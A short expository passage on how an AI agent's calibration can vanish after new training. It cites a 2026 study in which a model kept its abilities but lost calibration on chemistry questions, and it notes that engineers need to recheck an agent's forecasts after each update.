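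Calibration can also disappear when a developer trains the agent on something new. In *The Illusion of Certainty (2026)*, a model trained on tool use by a standard method lost its calibration completely on chemistry questions. A version whose confidence targets came from its measured success rate stayed better calibrated. The paper also found that a model can keep an ability through further training and still lose its calibration. An engineer would therefore need to recheck the agent's forecasts after each update, even if the agent still repairs login services as well as before.
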